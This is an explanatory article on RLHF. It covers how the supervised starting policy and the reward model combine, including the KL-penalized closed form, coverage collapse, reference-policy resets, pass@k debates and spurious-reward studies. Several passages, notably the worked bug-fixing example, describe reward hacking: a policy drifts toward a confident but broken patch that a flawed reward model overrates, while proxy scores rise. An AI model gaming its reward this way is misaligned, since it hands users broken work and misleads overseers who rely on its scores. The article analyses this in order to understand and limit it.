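# How the Starting Policy and the Reward Model Determine the Outcome of RLHF

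## The three stages of RLHF and how their products combine

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It is useful when people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't write a formula for a good answer. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarize text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that set the pattern for chatbots, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. In the paper's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

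RLHF has three stages, and the later ones build on what the earlier ones produced. First, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers from human comparisons between them. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score higher.

### What goes into each stage and what comes out

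A language model can be seen as a *policy* $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a pretrained model and a set of prompts with example responses, and raises the probability of those responses token by token. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the example responses, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. The result is the *starting policy*, written $\pi_0$ here, from which reinforcement learning begins. In SFT the model learns only from responses that someone else supplied, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from responses it has just generated itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference as the main dividing line in its survey of the field.

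The reward model needs a different kind of data. People see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better. To turn such choices into scores, most pipelines assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score $r$ and lets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the gap between the two scores:

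$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the gap between them, so the loss doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

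For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. This stage was closely tied to the one before. The reward model was a copy of a fine-tuned model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and Ouyang and colleagues used its score to pick their final SFT checkpoint. The SFT model's fit to held-out examples was getting worse after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes still improved both its reward model score and human ratings.

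Reinforcement learning takes the starting policy, the reward model and a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts probability toward responses that score well. The score is a *proxy reward*, used in place of the *gold reward*, the true quality that nobody can measure directly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption that the preference data reflect an unknown true reward, and the hope that increasing the proxy reward will also increase the true one.

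Because the proxy is imperfect, the usual objective also charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Computed with natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimization pressure. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

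Several algorithms can optimize for reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trained InstructGPT, raises the probability of responses that receive a higher reward than a second network predicted, and clips its updates to limit how far each step moves the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the second network, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead draws a group of responses to one prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that PPO moves much further from the starting policy, measured in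 KL, than best-of-n does.

Current pipelines keep this basic structure but use more kinds of *scorer*, meaning whatever supplies the reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that runs SFT, then six rounds of reinforcement learning against automatic tests and AI judges, and finally RLHF. The team put RLHF last to limit how long the policy trains on a reward it can game. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers use rules and test cases where a task allows it. For other tasks, they replace the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades responses against written rubrics.

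### Why the outcome is a product

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in full. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

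The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Dividing by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, repairs that and defines

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its proxy reward divided by $\beta$.

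SFT supplies one factor and the reward model supplies the other. Neither decides the outcome alone. For any two responses,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

which shows the exchange rate between them. If $y_1$ starts out ten times rarer than $y_2$, it needs a reward lead of $\beta\ln 10$ to draw level: 2.3 points when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.58 points when $\beta$ is 0.25. The same expression shows why a constant added to all the scores for a prompt has no effect, a fact that Rafailov and colleagues prove as a lemma, and why doubling every reward is the same as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little until one knows how widely the scores spread.

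Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. On this reading a reward model that overrates a response supplies false evidence, and $\beta$ governs how much weight the false evidence gets. One can see this by writing the proxy reward as the gold reward $g$ plus an error $e$:

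$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{g(y)}{\beta}\right)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the signal and the error together. It cannot do one without the other.

The derivation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution and an optimizer that runs to convergence, but actual training estimates its gradients from samples and stops early. The formula gives the optimum but doesn't describe how training approaches it. Korbak and colleagues concede, for instance, that their view does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

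Some current runs also drop the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in its objective. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie, even when the reward is perfectly correct. The starting policy then no longer appears in the formula, but it still matters in practice through the responses that training samples and the point at which training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance, and that PPO already restrains the policy at each step. The closed form is therefore best treated as a guide to the direction of change, and as an exact answer only in toy cases.

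### Three responses worked through

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug. Response A fixes it. Response B is a polite reply that changes nothing. Response C is a long, confident patch that makes the program worse. Their gold rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C because it is long and confident, so the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The starting policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, so its mean gold reward is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

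With $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.10 \times e^{1} = 0.272$ for A, 0.89 for B and $0.01 \times e^{2} = 0.074$ for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.236, gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.72 and 0.06, and the mean gold reward rises to 0.16. The reward model is badly wrong about C, but training against it still helps because most of the probability that B loses goes to A.

With $\beta = 0.25$ the exponents are four times as large. A's product is $0.10 \times e^{4} = 5.46$ and C's is $0.01 \times e^{8} = 29.8$. C now has 82% of the probability, and the mean gold reward falls to −0.67. The mean proxy reward has risen from 0.12 to 1.80, so someone watching only the proxy would think training had succeeded.

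Suppose the reward model and $\beta = 0.25$ stay the same and only the starting policy changes, so that C starts with a probability of 0.0001 and B with 0.8999. C's product falls by a factor of 100, to 0.298, while A's stays at 5.46. A ends with 82% of the probability, and the mean gold reward is 0.78.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL from its start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
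| Original start | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Trained from it, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Trained from it, β = 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.80 | −0.67 | 3.61 |
| Start with C rarer | 0.10 | 0.8999 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Trained from that, β = 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.74 |

Whether the same reward model helps or harms thus depends on the starting policy and the optimization pressure, so we can't judge whether it is good enough without knowing both. Starting with C rarer lets the policy tolerate more optimization pressure, but doesn't make it safe. From the original start, C overtakes A and the mean gold reward turns negative once $\beta$ drops below about 0.43. From the second start, this happens below about 0.14, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it happens in both runs.

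Best-of-n behaves much the same way, with a larger $n$ corresponding to more pressure. From the original starting policy, keeping the best-scoring of 16 draws gives a mean gold reward of 0.55, because 16 draws often include A and seldom include C. With 100 draws, C appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so the mean falls to −0.27.

### Four routes by which errors travel

The example simply assumed the reward model's mistake about C. In a real pipeline, the starting policy contributes to such mistakes through the preference data. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of samples from the fine-tuned model, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons likewise came from supervised policies. When two samples from the example's original starting policy differ, they are an A and a B 90% of the time. The reward model orders that pair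 correctly, so it would score 90% on such data even though it gets the other two possible pairs wrong. Making C rarer leaves less probability for optimization to increase, but it also gives people fewer chances to mark C down.

The starting policy also determines which responses reinforcement learning samples, at least early on, and the algorithm can only reward or punish responses that are sampled. A GRPO group of 16 draws contains at least one C about 15% of the time from the original start and about 0.16% of the time from the second. A short run from the second start might never sample C, and would then do better than the closed form predicts. A run can miss rare good responses in the same way. This is the problem of coverage, which is how readily a policy produces the best responses when sampled. Chang and colleagues accept this limit and, in most stages of their recipe, discard prompts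 that the policy never solves.

Errors in the reward model pass into the trained policy through the exponential. The proxy overrates C by 3 points, which makes C's weight about 20 times what the gold reward would have given it when $\beta$ is 1, and about 160,000 times when $\beta$ is 0.25. Apart from the KL penalty, reinforcement learning has no other information that could reveal the mistake. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for training only on prompts whose answers a program can check, since there is then no reward model whose noise could dominate the gradient.

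The trained policy's errors can also carry over to the next round. Ouyang and colleagues note that the last two stages can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model to them and training again. Whether this corrects an error or reinforces it depends on the people or models comparing the responses. After the bad run above, C would appear in about 97% of all pairs of unlike responses, so annotators who can see that the patch breaks the program would have many chances to mark it down. If C's confident manner misleads them too, the new data will reinforce the mistake. In DeepSeek-V4 the feedback is more direct, because the policy being trained is also the judge. Habits that one model picked up in training can also become part of another model's starting policy. Chang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their model on about nine million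 examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses written by earlier models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS.

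## What the starting policy lets reinforcement learning find

The dependence on sampled responses comes from the way the gradient is estimated. REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, follows the gradient

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

In practice, reinforcement learning samples some responses and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. A response that never comes up may still gain probability, but only if a similar one comes up and scores well, because they share the same network and an update that favors one can favor the other.

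This limit is easy to see with automatic tests that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the responses in a GRPO group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the group mean and the prompt contributes no gradient. The section on reward model accuracy covers how the spread of rewards affects learning more generally. Most of the evidence below comes from training on such tests, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because these tests are nearly always right, a failure to improve is more likely to come from the starting policy or the algorithm than from the reward.

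### Response coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give coverage an exact definition. For each prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ be the set of responses with the highest possible reward. The response coverage of a policy is

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction is the average number of draws it takes to see an optimal response, so smaller values are better. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. The prompts need 2 and 100 draws on average, so the coverage is the mean of these, 51. Inverting the mean success rate, 0.255, would give only about four draws. Coverage is much more sensitive than the mean success rate to the hard prompt, which is also where training has trouble. A GRPO group of eight responses to the hard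 prompt contains no success with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%, so only about one group in 13 gives any signal. On the first prompt, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures.

Coverage also bounds the failure rate of best-of-n. If a single draw succeeds with probability $p$, then $N$ draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is never more than $1/(pN)$. Averaging over prompts gives

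$$\Pr(\text{no optimal response in } N \text{ draws}) \le \frac{\mathcal{C}_\pi}{N}.$$

For the two prompts, this bound guarantees a failure rate below 5% once $N$ exceeds 1,020. The actual threshold is about 230, so the bound is loose, but using it doesn't require knowing how difficulty varies across the prompts.

"Optimal" here means optimal under whichever reward is in use. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the original starting policy has a coverage of 10 under the gold reward, which ranks the real fix first, and 100 under the proxy reward, which ranks the confident bad patch first. Good coverage of the response a reward ranks first is only useful if that response is in fact the best one. The choice and length of supervised fine-tuning also change coverage, as the next section describes.

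### How coverage can collapse while reward rises

As reinforcement learning changes the policy, coverage changes too. One might expect it to improve along with the reward, but it doesn't have to.

Take an invented case with one prompt. The best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2. A decent response has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6. The remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over a thousand worthless responses with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.74. Give each response its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. REINFORCE then changes each score at the rate

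$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\pi)\big).$$

This comes to 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the decent one. The decent response is less of an improvement on the average, but it comes up three times as often, so its score grows faster. Each worthless response is so rare that its score hardly moves. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the decent response's gain lowers the probability of all the others, including the best. With exact gradients and small steps, the best response's probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.11 before it starts to recover. The mean reward rises the whole time and is about 0.88 when that probability is lowest.

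Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can be far worse. For any target accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem with a single prompt and a starting coverage of at most 6, which means the starting policy produces the best response at least one time in six. On that problem, REINFORCE first lowers the best response's probability until coverage reaches $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}))$, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The number of steps it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, and stay there, grows at least in proportion to this coverage. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value roughly squares the coverage reached. Best-of-n needs only a fixed number of draws on the same problem.

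A run in this state looks as if it has converged. The standard analysis of REINFORCE bounds the missing reward by

$$J^\star - J(\pi) \le c\cdot \max_y \frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi(y)}\cdot \|\nabla J(\pi)\|,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is an optimal policy, $J^\star$ its reward and $c$ a constant. A tiny gradient therefore proves that the policy is nearly optimal only if the ratio in the middle is moderate. When the best response has become extremely rare, that ratio is enormous, and the gradient can vanish with plenty of reward still to gain.

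The usual KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the start, acts too weakly and too late to solve this problem. In the gradient, the penalty changes a response's effective reward from $r$ to $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, so a response whose probability has fallen by a factor of $K$ gets a bonus of $\beta\ln K$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bonus reaches 0.1, the gap in reward between the best and decent responses in the example, only when the probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A larger $\beta$ would act sooner, but would also hold the final policy near the start. With $\beta = 1$, the closed form from the previous section gives the best response only about a quarter of the probability. In general, Huang and colleagues show that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum requires a $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon$, and their lower bound holds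 for every $\beta$.

### Resetting the reference policy

Their solution is to keep the penalty strong but move the policy it refers to. Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round the current policy $\pi_t$ becomes the new reference, so the target for the round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If every round reaches its target exactly, the exponents add up and after $t$ rounds

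$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J^\star - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta\log\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}}{t}.$$

Twenty rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore end at the distribution that is optimal for a single run at $\beta = 0.05$, but they reach it gradually. In the invented case above, the probability of the best response rises from 0.20 to 0.24 in the first round and reaches 0.71 after the twentieth, without falling in any round. The bound depends on starting coverage only through its logarithm, so improving coverage from 51 to 5 cuts the number of rounds by a bit more than half.

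In practice, each round only approximates its target. Huang and colleagues show that if the approximation is close enough, then for most prompts every policy along the way is at least half as likely as the starting policy to produce an optimal response. Simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets then need a number of steps that grows only polynomially in coverage and $1/\varepsilon$.

The two halves of the theory rest on different assumptions. The lower bound concerns a constructed one-prompt problem with a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients. It shows that collapse can happen without sampling noise or interference between prompts, but it doesn't show how often collapse happens in language models. The full convergence guarantees assume "softmax linear" policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant,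 and a reward that is linear in the same features. This setup models training the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, and it treats a whole response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens. Training recipes from DeepSeek already include resets, but many others omit the penalty or take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which is a much rougher approximation than the theory assumes.

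Resets have a drawback if the reward is only a proxy. Because $t$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same target distribution as one run at $\beta/t$, resets weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original starting policy. A low starting probability then does less to limit how often the policy produces a response that the reward overrates. The proofs treat $r$ as the objective to maximize, including any errors in it.

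### Do trained models solve anything new?

If reinforcement learning works with what the starting policy samples, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Pass@1 measures how often a single try succeeds, while pass@k at large $k$ measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

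"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and members of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and tested on six benchmarks. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 tries. In a separate run, RLVR raised the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

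The two-prompt example shows how this can happen. Suppose training moves the success probabilities from 0.5 and 0.01 to 0.9 and 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, so someone who looked only at the average score would see an improvement. But pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.51, because the model now almost never solves the second problem, even in 256 attempts, and coverage worsens from 51 to about 5,000.

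Given hundreds of tries, a weak model could reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results also count against guessing, because a guessed program would have to pass every unit test. Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

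Two of the paper's side experiments are relevant to the theory above. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 substantially, so penalizing divergence from a fixed reference didn't preserve coverage in that run. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve, which makes sense because the examples come from outside the policy.

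*ProRL* (2025), a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reply. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* claims that long enough training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. ProRL also resets its reference policy periodically because, Huang and colleagues report, the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning. If coverage collapse is part of why ordinary runs narrow, the resets are a plausible reason for ProRL to do better. But ProRL also trains for longer, and we can't separate the two causes from its result alone.

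The evidence from 2026 is mostly closer to Yue's position, with one notable exception. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems with up to 256 tries, GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. The losses and gains are nearly equal, and some of both must be due to luck in sampling rare successes.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is the most detailed comparison. It covers 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang split each change in pass@1 into gains from finishing before the token limit, from being right once finished, and from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts, each of which it finished. The third part, called reach, also subtracts the problems that only the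 starting model solved. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of these gains.

Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from models finishing their answers within the token limit. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change in score. On the problems where trained models gained most at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 0.68 and their starting models scored 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens. For ProRL v2, which was trained under an 8,000-token limit, finishing more often accounted for the entire gain on physics. Training still raised the rate of correct answers on physics in all 16 recipes whose starting model already finished.

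A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it, so this definition makes new abilities easier to claim than Yue's does. Even so, the trained models showed very few. The main physics set has the opposite bias because it contains only problems that one particular untrained model sometimes solved, so Yang checked the result on 671 unfiltered problems. The study doesn't repeat ProRL's own tests, so it narrows the claim for prolonged training but doesn't settle it.

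Yang also tried to help an 8B model past the limit by giving it the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. None of the five methods for doing this clearly outperformed plain reinforcement learning on new problems. The model's success rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a success on that problem, as expected from the gradient formula.

The exception is agents, which act over many steps rather than answering once. *KARL* (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air on knowledge tasks. After three rounds, the trained model's best score in two tries exceeded the untrained model's best in sixteen, and it solved prompts that had previously gone unsolved. The paper presents this as learning beyond the base model. But sixteen tries is not many. Training that only made the base model's one-in-fifty solutions common would produce the same result, and Yue's curves often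 crossed only at tens or hundreds of tries.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new composite abilities by improving steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 12% of the time. Training added no new steps, but a thousand samples from the original model would almost certainly not have included a solution. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" means little unless it specifies the number of tries. For single-answer mathematics at the scales tested so far, the published results fit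 reweighting better than discovery. Discovery is more plausible in long tasks made of steps the model can practice, but few studies of these tasks have sampled the untrained model enough to tell.

### Random and incorrect rewards

If training mostly amplifies what the starting policy can already do, the reward may not need to be very informative. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

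| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But when Shao and colleagues used the same rewards on Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, rewarding answers at random or for being wrong mostly had no effect or made the models worse. Rewarding correct answers still helped OLMo.

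"Spurious Rewards" traces part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right far more often than its others. Training with any of the bad rewards raised the share to around 90% or higher. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and by 19.4 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote code very often but did worse when it did. Encouraging the same habit can therefore help one starting policy and harm another, depending on how well the habit works for that policy.

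Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their abstract, attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the responses were sampled. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so random rewards would otherwise cancel on average. If the limit is 20%, a token with an old probability of 0.02 can easily drift above 0.024. Further upward pushes then have no effect but downward ones still do, so random rewards pull it back on average. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because no probability exceeds 1, so it never gets that downward pull. This slightly biases training toward what the policy already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady rise in code and accuracy disappeared, and individual runs went up or down by chance.

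Other researchers suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a benchmark released after the model, it reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% of the problems correctly. On this account, spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve answers from its pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same hypothesis by looking for this retrieval in the network's layers.

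Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, look similar. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues also found that part of the apparent gain was recovery from an unsuitable chat template, which had made the untrained model look worse than it was.

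Contamination probably explains a good deal of the headline numbers, but perhaps not all of them. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar benchmark problems with changed numbers, which it couldn't do by recalling memorized answers. Long arithmetic expressions are also an odd test for the benefits of a problem-solving habit, so a null result on them can't fully rule those benefits out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy scorers in RLVR, adds a third explanation from the literature, that the clipping bias is too small to matter and the gains depend on the model's strength. The evidence given for this explanation is that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review leaves the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

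All three explanations make the outcome depend on the starting policy, and newer experiments support this without relying on Qwen's peculiarities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied correct and random rewards to successive checkpoints from one model's pretraining. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved only with correct rewards, and in mid-training some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science problems, but degraded at 50% on graph problems, as Llama did. A scorer that passes a trial with one model and one subject may therefore have succeeded only because of that pairing. A rising benchmark score is poor evidence that the reward was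 good unless a run with a deliberately useless reward fails to produce the same rise.

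## How supervised fine-tuning changes the gains from reinforcement learning

SFT determines much of what the starting policy produces when reinforcement learning samples from it. The examples set the form of an answer, such as where to put the final result or how to call a tool. They can add strategies that the pretrained model rarely uses, and they change how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. SFT can have either of two effects that Zhao and colleagues distinguish. It can make useful behavior reliably reachable, which they call "effective support expansion", or improve behavior that is already within reach, which they call "policy reshaping".

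The change in spread is easy to miss because an average benchmark score doesn't show it. At each position in an example, the model gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities. If the example continues with token $y$, SFT changes the scores in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v=y] - \pi(v).$$

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example's token and lowers that of every other token in proportion to its current probability, even if that other token would have led to an equally good answer. When the data contain several solutions to a problem, these updates partly cancel and the policy learns a mixture. When the data contain only one solution and training repeats it many times, the policy moves toward giving it all the probability.

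Entropy measures the spread at one position:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v).$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.056 nats.

### Why the best score after SFT can be a poor start

Suppose two hypothetical checkpoints are tested on two problems. Checkpoint A solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 0.05% of the time. Checkpoint B solves them 50% and 5% of the time. A has the better average, 45% against 27.5%. But a GRPO group of eight responses to the second problem contains at least one correct response 34% of the time for B and only 0.4% of the time for A. If reinforcement learning makes a checkpoint reliable on the problems where it regularly samples a correct response, B's average ends near 100% and A's near 50%.

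Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, looked for such reversals in hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each base model, they kept the reinforcement learning recipe fixed and varied the number of SFT examples, the number of passes over them, or the choice of examples. They scored each model by its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

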